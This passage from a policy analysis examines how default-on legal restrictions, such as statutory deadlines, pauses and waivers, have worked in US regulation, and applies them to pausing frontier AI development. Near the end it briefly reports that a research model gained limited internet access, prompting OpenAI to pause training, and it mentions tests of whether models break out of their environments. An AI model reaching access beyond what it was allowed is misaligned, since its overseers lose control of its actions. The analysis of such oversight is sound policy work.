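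The same amendments contained a default aimed at companies. Landfill operators had to apply for a permit by November 1985 or lose their temporary permission to operate. Fewer than a fifth of about 1,650 sites applied, and the rest closed. Many of the closed sites were probably bad, but the closures raised fears that the country would run short of places to put its waste. Congress had at least let EPA postpone the ban on a particular waste by up to two years if too few plants could treat it, and EPA used this power in its final rule.

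### Mortgages and debit cards

Lipton tests the argument about lawsuits on two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress wrote strict mortgage standards into the Act, including a duty for lenders to check that borrowers could repay. The standards would take effect automatically unless the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued its own rules within 18 months of opening. Lenders sent the bureau large amounts of data. They warned that its proposed fee limits would make small loans scarcer, and the bureau raised the limits for those loans. It finished its rules in January 2013, and nobody sued. When a later case threatened the bureau's existence, mortgage groups told the Supreme Court that losing the rules would be catastrophic.

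Congress set no default for the fees that shops pay when a customer uses a debit card. It told the Federal Reserve to keep them "reasonable and proportional" to costs. The Federal Reserve proposed a cap of 12 cents per transaction in 2010 but set it in 2011 at 21 cents plus 0.05 per cent of the price. Merchants sued and lost in 2014. A second group sued in North Dakota, won the Supreme Court's permission to proceed in 2024, and persuaded a judge to strike down the rule nationwide in 2025. The Federal Reserve's appeal was still pending when Lipton wrote.

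Lipton suspects that the Federal Reserve raised the cap because it feared a lawsuit from the banks, which could have gone back to charging unlimited fees if they had won. This is plausible, but the lawsuits that followed came from merchants, who wanted a lower cap. Merchants would have had even more reason to challenge the 21-cent rule under the statutory default Lipton imagines, about 10 cents, because winning would have cut the fee by more than half. A hammer deters lawsuits only from people who would be worse off under the default than under the agency's rule.

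The 21-cent cap, which Lipton also calls essentially meaningless, roughly halved the fee for the large banks it covered, from an average of about 44 cents in 2009. Congress therefore got a substantial rule without a hammer, though the rule was not secure.

Other differences between the two cases could explain much of the contrast. Card fees transfer money between two well-organised industries, so any limit gives one of them a reason to sue, and the "reasonable and proportional" standard left room to argue about the number. The mortgage rules gave lenders something they wanted, since a loan that met certain conditions protected the lender against claims that it hadn't checked the borrower's finances. The riskiest mortgages had also largely disappeared in the crisis, so lenders had less business to defend. Two cases can't separate these causes from the effect of the hammer, though the lenders'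 detailed comments suggest that they took the default seriously.

### When states had no approved clean-air plan

The closest American precedent for restricting an activity when a safety plan is missing or unapproved is a building ban in the Clean Air Act. In 1977 Congress told states to submit new plans by 1 January 1979 for every area that broke national air-quality standards, and EPA had to approve them by 30 June. After that, in any area without an adequate plan, no company could get permission to build or expand a major source of pollution, such as a refinery, if the project would add to the pollution that broke the standard. States could also lose federal money. According to Congress's auditors at GAO, about 150 million people, or about two-thirds of the population, lived in counties that broke the standards.

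Most states had not submitted their revised plans by the deadline, so the ban began across much of the country. Existing factories could still keep running, and smaller projects could go ahead.

EPA didn't want a long ban and looked for ways to end it. According to a memo on the sanctions in EPA's online archive (EPA, 2015), the agency could approve a state's whole plan, approve it for particular areas, approve it conditionally or reject it. With a conditional approval, EPA accepted an incomplete plan because the state promised to fill the gaps by a certain date. The agency had invented this category to keep the process from breaking down, and treated it as enough to lift the ban. In a 1982 case about Connecticut, a federal appeals court accepted conditional approvals in general but ruled that they could not lift the building ban.

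EPA did enforce the ban against some states. It rejected Kentucky's plan to control smog in three counties and stopped major construction there. A federal appeals court found in 1985 that the agency had this authority, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Dressman v. Costle* (1985).

The threat got most states to write new plans, but many areas still missed the 1982 deadline for meeting the air quality standards. EPA handled these failures with improvised arrangements that had little in common with what the statute prescribed.

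In 1990 Congress replaced the general ban with slower, milder penalties and kept the ban only in some areas where it already applied. Under the new system, EPA must first formally find that a state's plan is missing or inadequate. If the state hasn't fixed the problem within 18 months, EPA either withholds federal highway money or requires new factories to arrange pollution cuts elsewhere equal to twice what they will add. Six months later the other sanction applies too.

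The old ban took effect unless EPA acted. The new sanctions take effect only after EPA makes a finding, so a state with no plan avoids them for as long as EPA delays. Congress evidently preferred a penalty that officials would be willing to use, even though the change also lets them avoid using it.

The ban also mostly hurt the companies that wanted to build, even though state officials had to write the plans. The companies could only lobby the officials to hurry. A rule that stops Fennick until it has an approved plan works better in this respect, because Fennick writes the plan. The problem returns if Fennick has to wait for an agency to write regulations.

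### A research pause that outlasted its deadline

On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to US federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which alters viruses and other agents in ways that could make them more harmful or more contagious. The halt would last at least until a new policy took effect, and the White House science office had 120 days, until 2 September, to write that policy.

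The deadline passed without a policy. *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025) quotes Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of such research. Nickels saw no practical reason for the delay. The internal disputes had been about how much the public would see and whether officials could grant waivers.

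The policy came out on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late, but the pause continued. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that suspended projects would stay suspended until agencies had published their own guidance, due within 120 days, and set up an independent review board, due within 90. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the policy was due to be in operation by mid-November. If the agencies met that date, the pause lasted more than eighteen months instead of the intended four.

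The restriction therefore stayed in force, as intended, when officials failed to write the rules. But it seems to have covered the wrong projects. NIH told grant recipients to search their own work for dangerous research and report it by 30 June 2025, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine. In July NIH suspended 40 projects. Many involved bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public, and almost none involved viruses, Britschgi reports. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and prominent critic of this research, accused NIH's virology staff of deliberately leaving dangerous projects off the list. His accusation is hard to verify, but it is odd that an order prompted by fear of pandemics stopped so little virus research.

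The delay left scientists with harmless projects without funding for longer, and critics of the research had to wait for a clearer definition and stronger enforcement. An earlier pause had similar problems. The Obama administration stopped funding certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses in 2014, and funding resumed only in 2017, under a new framework. Critics say NIH kept paying for risky coronavirus research in the meantime.

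The final policy forbids federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, but projects that only might fall into that category can still get money after a risk assessment and an outside review (Mondaq, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, 2026). Institutions and their researchers make the initial decision about which projects those are (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026). The American Society for Microbiology objects that the definitions are broad enough to hinder work on infectious diseases.

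### AI pauses that end when rules exist

Suppose a statute bars Fennick's training run until a new AI agency is set up and has issued safety rules, much as the Sanders–Casar bill would. The hazardous-waste hammer worked because the people who had to write the rules disliked what would happen if they didn't. An agency head who favours the pause doesn't have that reason to write them and can let drafts circulate for years. A president who also favours the pause can leave the agency's top job vacant. Fennick could ask a court to order the agency to act, but EPA's first waste rules came about two years late even with a court order.

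A president who opposes the pause has an easier job. The agency could issue a two-page rule that makes developers publish a safety plan but doesn't require anyone to approve it. If the statute requires only "safety rules", the pause would end that day. Fennick wouldn't challenge a rule that freed it. The likely challengers would be groups that want the pause back. They would have the same incentive as the merchants in the debit-card case, because winning would restore the strict default.

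Congress can limit both manoeuvres by specifying what the rules must achieve and what happens if they are late.

| What the statute provides | Agency that favours strict limits | Agency that opposes them |
|---|---|---|
| No limit until the agency writes rules | Must write rules to restrict anyone | Can leave developers free by doing nothing |
| Pause until any rules exist | Can prolong the pause by doing nothing | Can end the pause with weak rules |
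| Pause until rules meet a minimum standard, with fallback rules after a year | Can prolong the pause for a year at most | Must meet the minimum or accept the fallback |

The minimum standard could, for example, require someone other than the developer to test each model for a list of named dangers, and allow the agency to refuse approval. The 1984 amendments similarly required treatment that substantially reduced a waste's toxicity or its chance of escaping. When EPA tried to relax the law's other main test, members of Congress could point to the exact words the agency had to follow. But the detailed wording also kept EPA from using its judgement where burial was safer than burning. Because the science of AI changes every few months, an AI statute should list the dangers and the agency's powers but let the agency choose the tests.

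The fallback could copy the food-labelling law. The agency would have to publish proposed rules within six months, and these would become final after twelve if it hadn't issued final rules by then. A hostile agency might propose weak rules, so a proposal should count only if it met the minimum standard. If the agency proposed nothing, a short set of rules in the statute would take effect. An existing department would then review developers' plans, because otherwise Fennick would have rules to follow but nobody to approve its plan.

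Congress would still have to write those short rules before anyone knows what level of risk is acceptable. EPA had a similar problem with hazardous waste and solved it by requiring the best treatment that anyone had demonstrated. An AI statute could likewise require every developer to match the best safeguards that any developer has shown to work, such as those that protect model weights from theft or monitor what a model does inside the company. Officials could apply this standard without first agreeing on an acceptable level of risk.

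A fallback standard based on the best existing safeguards has two drawbacks. A developer with an excellent safeguard might keep quiet about it to avoid raising the standard for its own future models, although it might also advertise it to burden its rivals. The more serious drawback is that the best existing safeguards may not be good enough for the most capable models, whereas EPA could usually rely on incinerators and chemical treatments that already worked. If legislators believe that no existing safeguard is adequate for a certain kind of model, they should exclude that kind from the fallback, keep the ban on it, and specify in the law what evidence would end the ban.

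The statute also has to address half-finished rules and plans, because officials who dislike a ban will look for a way to lift it without full compliance. EPA did this with conditional approvals, and a court didn't rule until 1982 that these approvals couldn't end the building ban. An AI law could allow conditional approval when the gap is minor, such as a late report on office security, and forbid it when a required model test is missing. It should also set a date on which the approval lapses if the developer hasn't filled the gap.

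## Can lawmakers and companies be kept from cancelling the restriction?

Nothing can fully prevent cancellation, because a legislature that can pass an automatic limit can also repeal it. The temptation is strongest when the limit starts to cause hardship. The US Congress blocked automatic cuts to doctors' Medicare fees with 17 separate laws before it abolished them. Yet California's 1976 ban on new nuclear plants has survived a Supreme Court case and repeated attempts to lift it.

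Limits seem to last when few voters feel the burden and several people or bodies must agree to end them. A statute can make cancellation slower and more public. Companies can drop their own limits more easily, because they usually need nobody else's consent.

### Why developers may not believe the threat

A legislator who votes for a strict default two years before it takes effect gets credit for being tough, and nobody has lost anything yet. When the start date arrives, the same legislator faces angry companies and worried customers, and a short postponement looks harmless. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The EU's late postponement of its high-risk AI rules followed this pattern. Developers who expect a postponement have less reason to prepare.

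In the earlier example of a halt to training, a thorough safety plan cost Fennick $30 million more than a thin one and ended the halt six months sooner, which was worth $864 million. If Fennick thinks there is a chance *c* that Congress will cancel the halt before it begins, the thorough plan is worth an average of

(1 − c) × $864 million.

That is more than $30 million unless *c* exceeds about 96 per cent, so a severe limit can give a company reason to prepare even if Congress will probably cancel it. If a mild limit costs Fennick $6 million a month, six months are worth only $36 million, and the plan stops paying for itself once *c* passes 17 per cent. But Congress is more likely to cancel a severe limit, and Fennick can lobby it to do so. If Fennick has no thorough plan, each percentage point that lobbying adds to *c* is worth $8.6 million to the company.

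### Seventeen rescues for doctors

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, pays doctors from a list of fees. A 1997 law set a target for total spending on their services and cut future fees automatically if spending went over it. Fees fell by 4.8 per cent in 2002. Congress then passed 17 laws between 2003 and April 2014 to block further cuts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015). Some of these laws lasted only a month, and Congress needed five of them to prevent cuts during 2010.

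Each time Congress blocked a cut to doctors' fees, the next cut became harder to accept. The original formula limited how far fees could fall in one year. From the end of 2006, however, whenever Congress blocked a cut, it also required fees to drop afterwards to where they would have been otherwise. If a formula requires a 5 per cent cut every year and Congress blocks four in a row, the cut due in the fifth year is about 23 per cent. By January 2012 doctors faced a cut of 27.4 per cent, which hardly anyone in Congress was willing to allow.

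A limit on AI training could become unusable in the same way. Suppose Congress caps training runs at 10^26 operations but postpones the cap every year, while Fennick's runs start at that size and triple annually. After four years, they would be 81 times the cap. A postponement should therefore set a new cap that developers could realistically meet when the postponement ends.

Congress also missed its own deadlines. Three of the rescues, all in 2010, came after the previous one had expired. Medicare waits at least 14 days before it pays an electronic claim, so two of these gaps closed before they affected payments. The third lasted from the end of May until 25 June, and Congress had to make the higher fees retroactive.

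Budget rules made it hard to abolish Medicare's formula for doctors' fees. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills cost, had to assume that the formula's cuts would happen, so cancelling them counted as new spending. In July 2012 the office estimated that freezing fees for ten years would cost $273 billion. By February 2013 the estimate had fallen to $138 billion, mostly because spending on doctors had grown more slowly than expected. President Obama signed the repeal on 16 April 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Medicare Access and CHIP Reauthorization Act of 2015 (MACRA; P.L. 114-10)* (2015).

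The formula still had some effect after Congress stopped obeying it. CRFB (2015), a group that campaigns for lower deficits, calculated that Congress had offset 98 per cent of the rescues since 2004, and credits the formula with $165 billion of deficit reduction. The group admits that some of the savings were gimmicks or lay years in the future. The Congressional Research Service notes that every rescue law also contained other provisions that increased spending. CRFB's estimate is probably too generous, but legislators who wanted savings regularly got a chance to demand them.

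An AI law could use postponements in the same way by requiring each one to come with a substitute, such as compulsory outside testing while the main limit is suspended. Congress could ignore that rule in its next law, but it would have to do so openly.

### Budget cuts that did take effect

The Budget Control Act of 2011 capped the part of federal spending that Congress approves each year. It also directed a joint committee of both houses to find at least $1.5 trillion in further savings over ten years, with automatic cuts to follow if it failed. The threat of cuts was supposed to force a deal, but the committee did not reach one.

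Congress then moved the start of the cuts from 2 January to 1 March 2013, according to the Baker Institute's *Reflecting on the Budget Control Act of 2011 and Its Relevance Now*. It also cancelled the first two months of cuts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act of 2011*. The cuts began in March, but four more laws, in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019, raised the caps.

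Whether the caps worked is disputed. The Congressional Research Service's *Were the Discretionary Spending Caps Effective?* (2023) finds that spending exceeded the original limits in most years, but that from 2012 to 2019 it stayed below what forecasters had projected before the Act. That comparison makes the caps look somewhat more effective than they were, because the forecast assumed that most spending would keep up with inflation, while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were winding down anyway. Still, the caps forced the parties to negotiate every two years. Congress appears to have loosened the caps more than it abandoned them.

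The difference between the budget cuts and the Medicare case is mostly political. In the Medicare case, both parties wanted to protect doctors' fees and argued only about how to pay for it. Neither party liked the budget cuts, but the cuts went ahead because the parties disagreed about what should replace them. A divided Congress might likewise keep an AI pause that most members disliked, because they couldn't agree on the safety rules that would end it.

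The visibility of the cuts' effects also mattered. In April 2013 the cuts forced air traffic controllers to take unpaid leave, which delayed flights, and Congress passed a remedy within a week. About 57,000 children lost places that year in Head Start, a preschool programme for poor families, but Congress passed no such quick exception for them.

### A nuclear ban that has lasted fifty years

California bans new nuclear plants until the state's energy commission finds that the federal government has approved a demonstrated way to dispose permanently of highly radioactive waste. The plants at Diablo Canyon and San Onofre were exempt. Under *Section 25524.2* of the California Public Resources Code (2019), the commission may accept and process applications in the meantime, but it can't grant one, and nobody may start permanent construction.

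Before a finding by the commission could lift the ban, the commission would have to report it to the legislature and wait 100 legislative days, during which either house could reject it by majority vote. If the commission reconsidered and reached the same conclusion, only a new law passed by both houses could stop the finding from taking effect. So the ban stays in place without legislative action until the commission makes a finding, after which the legislature must act to keep it. Congress could not copy the one-house veto, because federal courts don't let a single house overturn an official decision.

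The ban had opponents from the start. *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (Christie, 2026), an article for the Sierra Club, which supports the ban, says the utility PG&E had hoped to build ten nuclear plants along the coast. PG&E and another utility sued in 1978 and won in the trial court, which found that they would revive their plans for new plants if the restrictions fell. They lost on appeal, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban without dissent in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). Federal law reserves nuclear safety to the federal government, but the Court accepted California's explanation that the ban's purpose was economic, since a reactor with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down.

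The ban remains in force. The federal government has still not opened a permanent store for commercial reactors' waste, and about half a dozen bills to get around the ban have failed in the past twenty years, by Christie's count. In April 2026 an assembly committee blocked one that would have allowed small reactors. Another bill, AB 2647, would have exempted designs that federal regulators had licensed since 2005, but its author replaced the exemption with a study to get the bill through committee. Governor Newsom signed that version (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry*, 2026).

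Supporters of California's restriction on new nuclear reactors say it still serves its purpose because the waste problem is unsolved. Critics say it has outlasted that purpose because California now needs steady, carbon-free power and newer reactors produce less waste. Neither the state nor anyone who wants to build a reactor can meet the restriction's condition, because only federal officials can approve a disposal method, and they don't answer to California's voters.

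Other states have given up similar bans. Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026) reported in March that five had lifted theirs in the past decade, while 11 still restricted new reactors. New Jersey later ended a 1970s rule that also depended on waste disposal, according to Fox 5 NY's *NJ lifts 50-year block on new nuclear power plants*. Lawmakers there replaced a condition that nobody could meet with one that builders can meet now, the use of modern storage methods.

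### What makes a limit last

| Limit | Who felt the cost | What it took to end or relax it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare fee cuts | Doctors across the country, on a date they knew | A law that both parties wanted | Applied once, blocked by 17 laws, then repealed |
| 2011 budget cuts | Many programmes, a little each | A law, but the parties disagreed about the replacement | Began two months late, then loosened four times |
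| California's nuclear ban | Companies that had not yet built anything | A federal approval and a state finding, or a new state law | Still in force after 50 years |

California's ban on new nuclear plants has lasted partly because it never took away a power station that Californians already had. PG&E agreed in 2016 to close an existing plant, Diablo Canyon, but Governor Newsom delayed the closure in 2022 after heat waves had led to blackouts. The ban also prevents less construction than it seems to. Ralph Cavanagh, who helped negotiate the closure agreement for an environmental group, told Insurance Journal that no utility in the state had the slightest interest in building another reactor.

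An AI restriction should last longer if it applies before a model's release, when no customer depends on the model yet, than if it forces a withdrawal. The outcome could still be closer to Medicare's than to nuclear power's. Utilities that couldn't build reactors could earn money from gas plants instead, whereas a frontier developer has much less else to sell. Many voters also own shares in technology companies through their pensions, and they would notice a fall in the market long before they noticed the lack of a new model.

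Whatever helps a restriction survive can also keep it in place too long. An AI law could reduce that danger by requiring the legislature to vote every three years on whether the exit condition still makes sense. This would give opponents a regular chance to argue their case. The restriction would continue if the legislature failed to vote, so opponents couldn't end it just by stalling.

### Voting rules that protect a limit

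One rule of this kind comes from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The UN Security Council lifted its sanctions but wanted to be able to restore them if Iran broke the deal. An ordinary resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, so Russia or China could have blocked new sanctions.

Diplomats therefore made the return of sanctions the default. If a party to the agreement complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would come back unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Under this process, known as "snapback", vetoing the resolution could only help to restore the sanctions.

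Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four votes, with nine against and two abstentions. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. Both texts fell well short of the nine votes needed to pass, so no veto was needed to block them.

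Snapback also has two weaknesses that matter for AI. First, the United States tried to use it in 2020, two years after leaving the agreement, and most of the Council said it no longer had the right, so a law has to say exactly who may complain. Second, Russia, China and Iran refused in 2025 to accept that the sanctions were back. The voting rule determined the outcome under the Council's procedure, but it couldn't make those governments comply.

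Fennick's statute could let three separate agencies file a complaint about an approved model. After a complaint, the approval would lapse in 30 days unless all three voted to keep it. This would stop one friendly official from protecting Fennick, but Congress could still repeal the whole system. No country could repeal the Iran procedure alone, because a permanent member could veto the change.

Ordinary American procedure already gives a statute some protection, because a repeal needs a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the president's signature. These requirements didn't save the Medicare cuts, which almost everyone wanted to stop. They protect a limit only while a substantial minority still supports it. A California ballot initiative has stronger protection, because the legislature can't amend or repeal it without the voters' approval unless the initiative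 allows it. This also makes mistakes harder to fix, which is a serious drawback in a field that changes as fast as AI.

Under the Institute for Law & AI's proposal on the government's own use of AI, these hurdles would help keep the restriction in place. The proposal would ban certain uses, called "Protected Use Cases", unless Congress approved them. These might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. Cullen O'Keefe, who wrote the proposal, reasons that soldiers and civil servants can refuse unlawful orders, while an AI system could be built to obey every instruction and do the work of a whole department.

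The president couldn't waive the ban, and officials who wilfully broke it, or vendors who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. An approval could have an expiry date, list the changes officials may make to the system, and become void if they ignored a safeguard. O'Keefe would approve two categories in advance: narrow AI systems that are unlikely to displace many civil servants, and the testing and development of systems for the protected uses. The exception for testing needs a tight definition, or an agency could use a system on real suspects for years and call it a test.

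O'Keefe worries most that a gridlocked Congress would also block useful systems. The proposal includes a new congressional office of AI experts, with separate staff for each party, to help members judge what the president sends them. The office would make members better informed but not less partisan. A president whose party controls both houses could also put an approval into a large spending bill that few members read closely. Several of the Medicare rescues passed as part of larger bills, including one that funded the Defense Department.

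### Waivers that run out

A restriction with no exceptions gives lawmakers a reason to repeal it the first time it produces a foolish result. But exceptions can be used so often that the restriction limits very little. The Budget Control Act in effect exempted war and emergency spending from its caps. Congress could label spending as either, and the Act did not limit the total. Over ten years, nearly $2 trillion was spent outside the caps, according to the Congressional Research Service, with about $880 billion going to military operations abroad and about $920 billion to emergencies. More than half of the emergency spending came in 2020, during the pandemic.

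An AI law should limit the number of waivers as well as the grounds for them. Suppose an official may let Fennick use an unapproved model for 60 days to deal with a named emergency, such as an outbreak of disease. Two such waivers a year would suspend the restriction for about a third of the year, and six would suspend it for almost all of it.

Each waiver should name the model, the use and the people who may have access. When the waiver expires, the restriction should return automatically, so that an official who wants an extension has to ask for it in public. The official who grants a waiver should publish the reasons. If some of them are secret, a congressional committee could see the full version. Published reasons make it harder to call a commercial favour an emergency, and they give a court something to review.

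Expiry dates don't stop renewals, as the one-month Medicare rescues show. They are also useless for acts that nobody can undo. If a 60-day waiver lets Fennick publish a model's weights, copies will remain after the waiver expires. Temporary waivers should therefore cover only access that Fennick can switch off.

### Pauses that companies can cancel

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. It originally required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the safety measures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. This was a voluntary default-on restriction that applied once a model reached a capability threshold and lifted once working safeguards were in place.

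Anthropic weakened its pause commitment in stages, which Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. An escape clause at first covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The third version, from 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment.

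Anthropic mainly argues that a single company can't make the world safe by stopping. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it warns that if one developer paused and others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy was also flawed because it gave the company a reason not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, since crossing one could trigger an expensive pause.

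Critics and defenders disagree more about how much the promise was worth than about the facts. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that people had relied on the promise and that breaking it will make later agreements harder, but thanks Anthropic for being open about the change. Williams and Freund never thought a pause was likely. They were somewhat alarmed at first, but concluded that an honest, weaker policy was better than a strict one the company wouldn't follow. They also note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports.

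The policy itself says that the situation Anthropic feared, in which one developer pauses while careless rivals continue, had not yet arisen. Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise before it had prevented any training run. This is strong evidence that a company's promise to pause is easy to cancel. It is weaker evidence about a law, because a law would also bind Anthropic's American rivals, though not its foreign ones, and so remove much of its stated reason for cancelling.

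Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down anyway. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. So a leading developer will delay its work without a legal order, even after saying publicly that it can't promise to. But Anthropic chose when the delay would start and can decide when it ends, and Lifland expects the delay to gain only a few days. The episode doesn't show what Anthropic would do if a rival overtook it during a delay.

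Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Anthropic itself would make that judgment, and thezvi sees no explanation of how it would find out. According to thezvi, Anthropic has also already fallen slightly short of its promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, because it wants to protect its intellectual property.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI would judge Anthropic by its lobbying. In a post quoted by Common Dreams, he wrote that the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was the October draft, which would let the government block a model only in extreme cases. Amodei has since promised to make stronger legislation a top priority. If Anthropic backs a bill that could stop its own training runs, that will be better evidence of its willingness to be restricted than a delay it can end by itself.

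OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, as it described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). When OpenAI resumed, frontier training ran without live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

The company was thus willing to interrupt its most valuable work for eleven days to deal with a fault its engineers knew how to address. The pause gives little evidence of how it would respond to a danger with no known remedy, when nobody could tell the staff when they could resume work. Managers also chose to pause after an incident, so the decision doesn't show that OpenAI would obey an automatic limit whose timing it disliked.

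A company can make its own limit harder to cancel by giving somebody else a say. Under the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the board and a separate trust must approve a risk report if the decision to go ahead relies partly on how much the company adds to existing risk. California's SB 53 adds some outside pressure by requiring a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But Anthropic meets that law with a separate compliance framework, so the requirement presumably doesn't cover the Responsible Scaling Policy. If Anthropic put a promise to pause in the compliance framework, it could still withdraw the promise, but breaking it before withdrawing it would violate state law.

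## Would a default restriction survive in court?

A limit on training that Congress writes into law would probably survive in an American court. A rule that keeps a finished model off the market until the regulator answers is more likely to be struck down, because free-speech law may require the government to decide quickly and defend a refusal before a judge. A ban that an agency imposes on its own under an old law meant for something else is the easiest to overturn.

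### Are models speech?

Courts uphold an ordinary business rule if they can imagine a sensible reason for it. They require a much stronger reason for a rule that restricts speech, so Fennick would argue that its model is speech protected by the First Amendment.

*Governing AI R&D* points out that the Supreme Court has never decided whether software or AI output counts as speech. It predicts that courts would treat the parts of a model differently. They would probably protect training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss, but probably not a model's weights, which instruct a machine and which nobody reads. They would probably also protect text that a person produces with a model, partly because listeners have rights too. In 1965 the Court upheld Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues more broadly that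 AI output is speech rather than conduct, and that treating it otherwise would mean the government decides what models may output.

The best-known precedent for treating code as speech is weaker than its reputation suggests. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein needed a government licence to publish an encryption program online. A federal judge ruled that code is speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. But SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026) reports that the appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, then never finished the rehearing because the government had loosened its rules.

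A more recent case concerns a New Jersey law that makes it a crime to give unlicensed people the code for 3D-printing a firearm (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026). In February 2026 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment can protect code, but that the company Defense Distributed hadn't offered enough facts to show that its own code was expressive (Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation*, 2026). In August the company asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something needs any further sign of expressiveness (Defense Distributed, 2026). Under the appeals court's test, Fennick would struggle to show that its weights express an idea to anyone. It would do better to argue that banning the model also blocks the text people would have written with it.

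### Training, internal use and publication

Courts would probably treat a compute limit as a limit on conduct. During training, a developer runs electricity through chips, and nobody receives a message. Fennick's best reply is that a government can't escape the First Amendment by restricting the tools of speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell mostly on a few large newspapers, and a compute limit would also fall on a few companies. But Minnesota had singled out the press, whereas a compute limit applies equally to a chatbot and a model that designs proteins.

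A limit on internal use would also be fairly likely to survive in court if it covered actions, such as letting a model run AI experiments without supervision. A rule against engineers reading the model's answers would be harder to defend.

Fennick's speech claim is strongest for release, since the public would receive the model's output. A ban on publishing AI research would be even more vulnerable than a limit on release. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing secret documents about the Vietnam War. *Governing AI R&D* reads that case as requiring the government to show direct, immediate and irreparable damage. A federal judge did block a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

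### A licence to release

A law that requires official permission before publication is a "prior restraint". Courts distrust these laws but allow some of them. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide promptly, go to court to defend a refusal and bear the burden of proof there. In 1990 the Court ruled against a Dallas licensing scheme for adult businesses, partly because it set no effective deadline for decisions.

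Those requirements conflict with approval regulation, which can keep a model off the market when the regulator is late and puts the burden of proof on the developer. If *Freedman* applied to Fennick's release, both features would be vulnerable to legal challenge.

*Freedman* doesn't apply to a permit system that operates regardless of what people say. In 2002 the Court let Chicago require permits for large events in its parks without those safeguards. Whether an AI licence resembles a park permit depends on what its tests measure. Testing whether a model breaks out of its test environment concerns behaviour, but testing whether it explains how to make a nerve agent concerns the content of its answers. A content rule must be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. That standard is hard to meet, but in 2010 the Court upheld a ban on teaching terrorist groups even peaceful skills,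 without requiring proof that an attack was near. *Governing AI R&D* argues that a court would accept this reasoning more readily for biological weapons than for loss of control over AI.

A licensing law also can't give officials unlimited discretion over speech. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill required separate permits for hardware, training, holding weights and deployment, and scored applicants partly on their reputation. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". In *RTFB*, thezvi (2024) dismisses that as crying wolf, but worries that officials could refuse a permit to a company that had annoyed them. Duffield's objection is much stronger for the deployment permit than for the hardware permit.

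Officials have already punished an AI developer for its opinions. After Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using it, and the defense secretary declared the company a supply chain risk. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that this was unlawful retaliation for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. The government could still appeal, and a different court had earlier refused Anthropic emergency relief in a related case (Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California*). Lin could rely on officials' public statements about Anthropic's "arrogance", but an official who never answers Fennick's application would leave much less evidence of retaliation.

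*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech safeguards into any licence for weights, even though nobody knows whether weights are speech. Adding such safeguards to Fennick's statute would mean that if the cabinet secretary missed the final 30-day deadline, the government would have to ask a court to extend the ban on release. That ban would lapse after, say, 60 days unless the judge agreed. The ban on training could continue without a court order.

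### How much Congress has to decide

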